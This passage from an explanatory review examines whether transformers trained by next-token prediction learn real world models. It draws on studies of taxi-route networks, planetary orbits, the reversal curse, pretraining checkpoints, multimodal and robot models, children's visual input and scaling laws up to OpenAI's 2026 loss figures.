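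Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi trips through Manhattan. Each trip was a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north, east". They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third on random walks. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

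The three networks failed a stricter test, which checked whether they allowed the same continuations for two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. On a scale where the true map scores 1, they scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

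Detours exposed the practical cost. This table gives the percentage of trips that remained valid when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a network's turns with random legal ones:

| Turns replaced | Shortest routes | Varying traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| 1% | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| 10% | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 74 |

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replied in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the vectors inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the vectors at least 90% of the time. They could also work out where a turn would lead in 89% of cases. When they edited the vectors to move the taxi to another intersection, the network chose the correct turn for the new place in 93% of test scenes, compared with 8% after random edits.

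So this network had learned a good map but sometimes lost track of its location. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so a signal for one partly activated others. The signal for the true location weakened late in long trips that were still far from their destination, a situation that training almost never included. The signal for another intersection could then become stronger, and the network would make a turn that was legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under deliberately unhelpful detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so losing track of location explains only some of those failures.

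Their reply doesn't hold for the other two networks. A network of the same size trained on varying-traffic routes had reliable representations of only 17% of intersections, and Beckmann and colleagues could recover where a turn led in 12% of cases. A network trained only on efficient trips can predict them with little representation of the streets they avoid.

A different training objective may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) added a second task, predicting the network's own next internal state, and the resulting map was more consistent. The task resembles LeCun's idea of predicting states instead of raw data. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk networks, the second task raised the recovery of streets from 82% to 95%, but success under detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. Changing from efficient routes to random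 walks made far more difference.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the force behind them. They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

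Then they gave the network 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented force should need few examples, but the predictions were poor. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used software to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas. One of them was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

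which doesn't even depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on three leading reasoning models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and force values for ten of them, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates of the missing values were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the training data of all three, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

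*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the failure to tokenisation. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and each token began with a random vector, so before training the vectors for positions 3,500 and 3,501 were no more alike than those for positions 1 and 7,000. The network never formed an accurate map of space, so it lacked the distances it needed to compute gravity.

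Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short interval Δt

$$r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t-\Delta t) - \frac{GM\,r(t)}{|r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A linear probe could recover the force almost exactly from a network limited to two positions. With 100 positions, the probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost exactly, but the force less accurately.

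The network with 100 positions also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's ellipses predicted better than Newton's law, so training did not favour the law. Ellipses are a rule too, but one that helps less with new tasks, such as working out forces. The reply also weakens the case for the recipe, because Liu and colleagues got the force to appear by abandoning tokens and restricting the network's memory, a restriction they chose because they already knew the physics. Reading the force with a probe is also an easier test than having the network apply it to a new task.

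Vafa and colleagues found mixed results on Othello. Networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and predicting a legal move requires no finer distinction. But pretraining on moves taught something that transferred to another task. A transformer trained to judge which colour had more discs reached 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict moves and 75% if it had not.

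### Likely answers and one-way facts

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

A predictor whose decoding is uncertain would behave this way. Suppose the correct word is rare, and the letters favour it over a common word by 4 to 1, but the common word appears 20 times as often in text. Combining these gives odds of 5 to 1 for the common word, so the model writes the wrong answer. Favouring common words is useful when reading smudged text, where a common word is usually the better guess.

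McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate and used fewer tokens when the answer was likely. Writing out the steps reduces guessing because each step handles a single letter. A current model that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a short program that works equally well on any message.

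Language models can recall a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other, a failure called the "reversal curse". Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This gap could simply reflect how rarely people write about the parents, so the researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed it, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one.

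Next-token training explains the asymmetry. A sentence with the name first trains the network to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. The models could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference but did not make it when they learned the fact in training. People have a milder form of the same problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

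Developers can reduce the effect by including facts in both orders in the training data, or by using a model that doesn't predict text left to right. LLaDA, a 2025 diffusion language model, beat GPT-4o at supplying the previous line of a poem. A model with a search tool can also look up the composer, although this doesn't change what the model can recall on its own.

### Sudden switches during pretraining

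*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) found that language models can switch back and forth between surface patterns and something more general during training. It is usually assumed that models start with surface patterns and gradually replace them. Wen, Wu and colleagues studied checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of models whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions.

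Their six tests present a tempting pattern that leads to a different answer from the task itself:

| What the model sees | Answer from the pattern | Answer from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Equations whose answer is always 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Film reviews with the labels swapped, then a new favourable review | Positive | Negative |
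| Obvious truths and falsehoods, then a claim that Mercury's day is longer than its year | False | True |
| A bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more; how much is the ball? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| About 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then a question about that person's doctor | An unrelated name | The right doctor |

In most of the tests, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers, so a badly formatted reply could not affect the score. On the sums that count upwards, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar jumps occurred across models and tests.

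They ruled out several simple explanations:

- Scores on ten ordinary datasets were steady, so the models were not fluctuating at everything.
- The jumps also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so a strict pass mark did not create them.
- One more training step barely changed the answers, even with a large step size, so the checkpoints were not balanced on a knife edge.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps but did not remove them.

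Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which one the model uses. They tested the second claim by continuing to train one checkpoint on data that had favoured either the pattern or the task in the original run. Each selection moved the model steadily in the expected direction, while a model trained on randomly chosen data kept switching between the two. This was a small experiment on one test, and the competition for capacity is still a conjecture.

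Larger models performed better and behaved more consistently across datasets, but on harder tasks their behavior still switched during training. On a letter-counting test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 stayed near 0% throughout pretraining, while the larger OLMo3 often solved such problems but sometimes failed. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the larger model could identify Adolf Hitler from scattered facts about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

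The advantage of size also disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of computation. A larger model uses more computation on each token, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from the extra computation. The switching persisted even though the models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a standard formula recommends for their size.

Wen and colleagues also gave the same mathematics training to two checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on these toy tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3% on a test of graduate-level science, and the later one scored 29.8%. A developer who automatically uses the last checkpoint may therefore miss a better one.

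The labels "parrot" and "intelligence", which Wen and colleagues use for the two kinds of answer, are too strong. In the counting test, both "do the sum" and "add one to the last answer" fit every example, so the examples don't show which one the user intends. Following the examples counts as intelligent in the review test but can count as parroting in the counting test. All the tests use base models that answer immediately, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. Still, the jumps show that a model can have both solutions available and that ordinary benchmarks may not reveal which one it will use.

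### Why a yes-or-no answer doesn't fit

A network can learn some parts of a rule without learning others, as the taxi networks show. According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network trained on shortest routes had a poor map but a working internal compass. When they set the compass to a new direction, the network followed that direction to within about 26 degrees. One random-walk network learned to make legal turns and track its direction before it learned to track its location accurately. A smaller random-walk network had no better a map than the large one, but it handled detours better (77.5% against 63%) because it lost track of its location less often.

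A more useful answer specifies which rule the network represents, whether the network uses it, and on which inputs it stops working. Othello-GPT does well on all three points when predicting legal moves. The random-walk taxi network represents and uses its map but fails to track its location on unfamiliar trips. GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in its prompt but not one it had learned in training.

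Next-token prediction can produce rules, so critics can't dismiss a model just because it was trained to predict. But a network that predicts accurately may not have learned the rule people care about, because another method may work as well on the training data. What it learns depends heavily on whether the shortcut causes prediction errors during training, as it did with random walks but not with efficient taxi routes.

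Predicting internet text probably teaches both rules and surface patterns. The text contains addition in many forms, including mistakes and corrections, so a shortcut that works for some sums will fail on others, and a model is likely to learn a dependable rule. A rare laboratory procedure may appear only a few times, always with the same order of steps and without anything going wrong. The model is then likely to learn the steps but not how to adapt them when one fails.

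## Whether the recipe carries over to images, sound, robots and scientific data

A written laboratory procedure leaves out much of what a technician sees, hears and feels while following it. A model that could learn from pictures, sounds and movements as well as text would depend less on what people write down.

People who say that the recipe carries over to images, sound, robots and scientific data such as proteins may mean that a transformer works when trained on such data from scratch. Or they may mean that what a network has learned from text makes it better at handling them.

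### Turning other data into tokens

A transformer can process anything represented as a sequence of vectors. Software can cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14 squares, or 196 tokens. Each square has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers in all. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to get a vector the same length as its word vectors, then adds a code for the square's position.

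This is enough for reading images. To generate them with the same loss as text, the network also needs a finite list of options to assign probabilities to. Developers train a separate network, a tokenizer, to replace each patch with the closest entry in a numbered codebook. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook of about 131,000 entries for images and one of about 4,000 for sound. Its sound tokenizer produces 40 tokens a second of about 12 bits each, or about 480 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for a recording with 24,000 16-bit samples a second. The transformer can't recover detail that the tokenizer discards.

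| Data | Method | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image of 224 × 224 pixels | Squares of 16 × 16 pixels | 196 |
| One minute of speech | 40 codes a second | 2,400 |
| One minute of video at 24 frames a second | 196 tokens per frame | 282,240 |
| One small movement of a robot arm | One of 256 values for each of 7 quantities | 7 |
| One alpha chain of human haemoglobin | One token per amino acid | 141 |

A transcript of the same minute of speech would take only about 200 tokens, but it would lose the speaker's tone and accent. Dividing an image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels would give 784 tokens. Because attention compares every pair of positions, it would make 16 times as many comparisons as with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For video, developers usually compress several frames into one set of codes.

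The robot example in the table is OpenVLA, a 2024 model built on the language model Llama 2. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) describes how OpenVLA predicts a robot's next command from camera images and a written instruction, the way a language model predicts the next word. The command's seven quantities are movement in three directions, rotation about three axes, and the gripper. If the sideways movement can range over 10 centimetres, each of its 256 values covers about 0.4 millimetres.

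LeCun criticises this approach for video. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that many people's instinct has been to "just tokenize the world", and that it "doesn't work that well". This is the same objection he makes to predicting raw data, and it is weaker against a system that only has to recognise what is in a picture or choose a movement.

### The same architecture on other data

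In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied a nearly unmodified transformer to image patches. The convolutional networks that dominated the field had built-in assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. The vision transformer had to learn most of this from data. Trained on 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. After pretraining on about 300 million, it overtook them, and the largest version classified 88.55% of the ImageNet test images correctly.

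However, those 300 million images came with labels, which the network learned to predict. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead trained a smaller version to fill in hidden patches, which is closer to how language models learn, it reached 79.9%, about 4 points less than with labels. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun said that the architecture was good but that training it to reconstruct damaged images had failed to produce good general-purpose features.

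DeepMind's Gato (2022) applied next-token prediction to text, captioned images, Atari games, simulated robots and a real arm that stacked blocks, all with a single transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, it scored at least halfway between random play and the expert it had learned from. This showed that one set of weights could hold many unrelated skills. But Gato mostly imitated recordings of specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it did not have to work out the tasks for itself. DeepMind also tried it on four tasks left out of training. The earlier training helped with some of them, but not with the Atari game Boxing.

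Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, returned to Atari with much less data, using 100,000 interactions (about two hours of play) for each of 26 games. An image network compressed each frame into a vector, and a transformer similar to GPT-2 took past frames, actions and rewards as input and predicted the next frame's vector. A third network could then train on these predictions instead of the real game.

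Kim first trained a separate transformer for each game, with between 2 and 96 layers. The effect of size depended on the game:

| Effect of adding layers | Number of games | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | 12 | Assault |
| Worse predictions | 6 | Amidar |
| Worse predictions, then better ones | 2 | Pong |
| Little change beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway |

The larger models did worse on games like Amidar because they memorised the two hours of play. When Kim trained one transformer on all 26 games, making it larger never hurt its predictions for any game once it was large enough to fit its training data. But on the four games compared, transformers of the same size trained on a single game still predicted better than the joint one. Adding data from other games prevented memorisation but left less of the network's capacity for each game.

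Players trained inside the predictions reached a median of 77% of the way from random play to an expert's score. This result is from the single-game models, so it is not evidence of a capable general player. The two-hour budget also does not count the hundreds of millions of interactions that the expert agents had practised for before making the recordings. Kim mixed in random actions, but their share fell to 40% after the first 1,000 steps and 20% after 10,000. The transformer quickly learned how each game works, but it did so from recordings of an agent that had already learned which parts of the game were worth reaching.

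The transformer has spread widely in science, often with changes. LeCun says in his conversation with Manyika that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape, uses attention but adds operations designed for geometry, such as one that helps keep the distances among three amino acids consistent. ESM3, a 2024 protein model from EvolutionaryScale, is closer to a language model. It represents a protein's sequence, structure and function as tokens and learns to fill in hidden ones. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein whose sequence was only 58% identical to the nearest known one. Evo 2 (2025), from the Arc Institute, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter, but most of its layers use convolutions instead of attention.

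The transformer has carried over to other kinds of data better than next-token prediction has. The vision transformer learned from labelled images, ESM3 learned to fill in missing parts of proteins, and Kim's transformer learned to minimise the squared error of the vector it predicts. None of them was pretrained on internet text.

### Whether learning from text helps

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Kevin Lu and colleagues tested the second claim. They froze GPT-2's attention layers and the small networks between them, so that only about 0.1% of the weights could still change, mainly in new input and output layers. When sorting small photographs into ten categories, this network reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for a transformer trained from scratch and 61.7% for a frozen network with random weights. It also did better than both at sorting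 proteins by their folded shape, though its accuracy was only 12.7%. They concluded that, from training on text, the network had learned computations that work on any data.

Later that year, Danielle Rothermel and colleagues showed in *Don't Sweep Your Learning Rate Under the Rug* that the comparison's result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. With a well-chosen rate for every network, the frozen one lost its advantage. Pretraining on text still matched or beat training from scratch on all their tasks, but only if the whole network kept training. Pretraining on text therefore seems to give a network a useful starting point for other data rather than a finished set of universal computations.

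Another test used no further training at all. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on text, predict the bytes of greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They turned its predictions into compressed files:

| Data | Chinchilla | Standard format |
|---|---|---|
| Image patches | 43.4% of original size | 58.5% (PNG) |
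| Speech | 16.4% of original size | 30.3% (FLAC) |

Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the compressed total includes the model, Chinchilla does worse than PNG on any collection of image patches smaller than about 930 gigabytes. Much smaller transformers trained on Wikipedia text made the image data larger, so training on text does not produce the ability to compress images at every scale.

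The most likely explanation is in-context learning. After a few hundred bytes, a large model can pick up that neighbouring values tend to be similar and use this to predict the next pixel. This is real transfer from text to other data, but it doesn't require the model to recognise what the picture shows.

### Robots that start from a language model

Robots are a more demanding test, because a useful robot has to connect words with what it sees and does. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a large model pretrained on web text and images and fine-tuning it to output robot actions as tokens. RT-2 succeeded at 62% of tasks in unfamiliar situations, up from 32% for its predecessor, which had learned mainly from robot data. It could also follow instructions that depended on facts from the web, such as picking out a toy of an extinct animal. RT-2 was far larger than its predecessor, but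 size alone doesn't explain the gain, since a 5-billion-parameter version did very poorly when DeepMind trained it from scratch on robot data.

Researchers call such systems vision-language-action models. By June 2026 they had become a common way to train robots, according to *LA4VLA* (2026), with strong results in simulation and on real objects. Developers have also moved away from pure next-token prediction in robotics. Physical Intelligence's π0 adds a separate "action expert" to a pretrained vision-language model. The expert starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a smooth movement. π0's successor, π0.5, learns from action tokens during pretraining and gets an action expert afterwards.

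Fine-tuning on robot data can damage what the model learned about language, which limits how much these robots gain from the web. Some developers prevent this by blocking the action expert's training signal from reaching the language model, as *APT* (2026) describes.

A robot can also learn to ignore its instructions. If every training scene with a red cup shows an arm picking it up, a model can predict the movement from the image alone, and it may still reach for the cup when someone asks for the bowl beside it. The taxi networks learned the same kind of shortcut from efficient routes. *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (September 2026) observes that pretraining on actions does not by itself prevent this. Its proposed method first trains the action expert to move without images, given the position where each short movement should end. Images can then influence the expert only through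 a narrow channel that has learned to predict that position. *LA4VLA* also starts training without images, using 33,000 examples that pair instructions with movements. Both methods change the robot's training but keep the pretrained model.

Robots could practise in worlds generated by video models. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes the field in mid-2026. Google's Genie 3 turned a written description into a realistic scene that a software agent could explore, but only for a few minutes and with few possible actions. World Labs warned that cities in such worlds might look flawless from above but "fall apart" when someone tried to drive through them. Oliver Cameron, who runs the video-model company Odyssey, compared current general-purpose world models to GPT-2. Developers of these models want first-person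 video of ordinary chores, which is so scarce that some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

LeCun's preferred method has had some success too. *Transformer* reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 could move objects it had never seen before. V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract vectors instead of tokens or pixels, but it is built from transformers, so its success is stronger evidence against next-token prediction than against the architecture.

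### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun argues that a model needs video because children take in so much more through their eyes than anyone could read. In the March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 20\ \text{MB/s} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

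A language model at that time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each, so the child had received more than 50 times as much data. By July 2026, LeCun's own figures no longer showed this gap. His Paris estimate put the child's visual input and the internet's text at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web. His new total for the child implies a rate of 1.7 megabytes a second, less than a tenth of the earlier one.

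The total depends mostly on where in the visual system one measures. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, and the optic nerve 100 million or fewer. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience review, gives 1 million bits a second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the main input layer of the visual cortex. Zheng and Meister also estimate that people can act on about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types 10 characters a second, and each character carries about one bit because English text is predictable.

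Over 16,000 hours, these rates add up to very different totals:

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Bytes by age four |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-sensitive cells of one eye | 1.6 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 160 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Optic nerve, Zheng and Meister | up to 100 million | up to 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Signal leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7 × 10¹² |
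| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Information a person can act on | 10 | 7 × 10⁷ |

In the first row, the child has more than a hundred times as much data as 10¹⁴ bytes of text, and in the last row, less than a millionth as much.

Fridman objected in the interview that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more useful information than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language is only an approximate description of the world. He said that imagining how a bottle would look after a quarter turn has nothing to do with words. By 2026 he accepted that video is redundant but maintained that it is dense with information about how the world works.

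Zheng and Meister's figures support a stronger version of Fridman's objection. Someone who memorised information at the fastest rate humans can manage, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister argue that people don't absorb much more unconsciously, citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The stripes narrowed the range of angles the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40. Zheng and Meister calculate that even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

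This measures how much the kittens learned, which can be far less than the data they needed to learn it. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but people needed generations of observations to find it. A low rate of useful information therefore doesn't prove that a learner could do without the rest of the video.

People born blind are better evidence against LeCun's argument. They miss most of the bytes in his calculation, yet they grow up as intelligent as sighted people. Human intelligence therefore can't depend on large amounts of raw visual data. But blind children still touch and move things, so their development doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

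### Training on text and images together

Experiments can test more directly whether images add something that text lacks. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion tokens from captioned images and illustrated documents. These models did better than text-only ones at spatial puzzles written entirely in words. Something they learned from pictures carried over to text, the kind of benefit LeCun would expect, but the models were ordinary transformers with images cut into patches.

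Wu and colleagues estimate that adding images also increases the total computation needed to match a text-only model's text loss, by 4.7% with one multimodal token for every ten text tokens and by 16.9% with three for every ten. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about the same when the models were trained on equal amounts of text.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured such effects across text, images and sound in 268 training runs. In their formula, other data change how much each token of text is worth. In simplified form,

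$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{vh}$$

where D is the number of text tokens, h is the share of the training mix taken up by, say, images, and v is positive if images help with text and negative if they interfere. If v were −1 and images made up 20% of the mix, 100 billion text tokens would be worth only 82 billion. The full formula also includes competition for the network's capacity and the declining value of repeated data.

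One study found that text and images interfered with each other. Images interfered even more with sound, while sound had almost no effect on text or images. Repeating images or sound more than twice brought little benefit, and five passes over 5 billion tokens did worse than one pass over about 15 billion fresh tokens. This is a problem for any kind of data that is hard to collect.

*Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Visual data did not make its models worse at predicting text, and adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved the images they generated. Varied pretraining also prepared a model for questions about pictures better than extra data of the same kind as the test, so more training alone doesn't explain the benefits of mixing. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how their models handled images. Khandelwal and colleagues'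 models predicted images as codes from a fixed list, while those in *Beyond Language Modeling* learned to remove noise from images.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that simple tasks in one kind of data helped with the other, while complex tasks competed for capacity. The best arrangement was a single transformer that shared its attention layers between text and images but gave each its own feed-forward networks, which process every position separately.

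Larger models may suffer less from such competition. According to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026), a 2023 study by Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues modeled the benefit of combining two kinds of data as constant and the competition between them as shrinking with more parameters and data. Beyond a certain size, the benefit should outweigh the competition. The largest model Khandelwal and colleagues used to check their formula had 12.6 billion parameters, so the interference they measured may not persist in the much larger models that leading developers train.

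## Whether larger pretraining runs keep paying, and whether the text will last

Developers can estimate how well a very large model will predict text before they train it. They train many small models, fit a formula to the losses, and extrapolate. The best-known formula of this kind, called a scaling law, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 transformers:

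$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are constants that the fit supplies. Each term covers a different source of error:

- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word with certainty.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from a network too small to represent every pattern in the text.
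- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from learning on a limited sample of text.

DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares it with a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
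| Limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Limited text | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Computation grows roughly with N times D, so the larger run uses 100 times as much. It halves the part of the loss above E, and halving that part again would take about another hundredfold increase in computation.

More parameters can't make up for a lack of text. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law predicts that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85 if trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier law, which OpenAI published in 2020 (Kaplan et al.), implied that developers should use most of their extra computation to make models larger. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which was four times larger but used about the same computation on less text.

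DeepMind's constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI read the data points off one of DeepMind's charts and repeated the fit. They got a floor of E = 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The corrected law gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model, so the hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12. The original forecast of 1.81 is below the new floor, so under the corrected law no increase in model size or training text would reach it. The new fit still supports the advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

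### What a small fall in loss can buy

Because the loss is an average over every token, a fall of only 0.12 can be a substantial improvement. On a passage of 1,000 tokens, it multiplies the probability the model assigns to the actual text by about 10⁵³. If the whole improvement fell on one token in twenty, the model might raise the probability of the right token in those places from 5% to 58%.

We can't use the law to predict which places those will be. It also describes an average, while most useful tasks require many correct steps in a row, so small errors compound as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 97%, its chance of completing a 20-step task goes from 12% to 54%. To a user, this smooth improvement looks like a new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023)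 that many reported jumps in ability disappear when the test gives partial credit.

That explains how smooth progress can look sudden, but a developer who wants to predict when a model will write working programs would need the success rate on each step, which the law doesn't give. Low loss on a text also doesn't mean that its content is easy, since a proof in a conventional style can be more predictable than a rambling personal blog.

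### The plateau of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later, Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as the field knew it "will unquestionably end", because computing power was growing but there was only one internet.

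OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was OpenAI's largest and most expensive model at the time, yet it did worse at mathematics than smaller models trained to reason. OpenAI stopped selling access to developers that July.

The losses Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026 make it possible to check what happened. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other figures come from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

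| Model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's test code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

People who said pretraining had stalled were right about most of OpenAI's products. The base model under o3 was barely better than GPT-4, which was two years older. But GPT-4.5, the only much larger run in that period, lowered the loss, as expected from a scaling law. People were disappointed because they noticed so little of the improvement for the price. In 2026 the loss fell well below 0.8. Raschka, who had said throughout 2025 that pretraining was boring but not plateauing, took the figures as confirmation.

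OpenAI's chart doesn't show that larger runs caused the fall in loss, however, because it plots loss against dates. A scaling law relates loss to the number of parameters and the amount of text. Raschka would like the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data and methods.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

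Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. That ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on the fitting method.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear when loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70. From GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, or almost three years at the old one.

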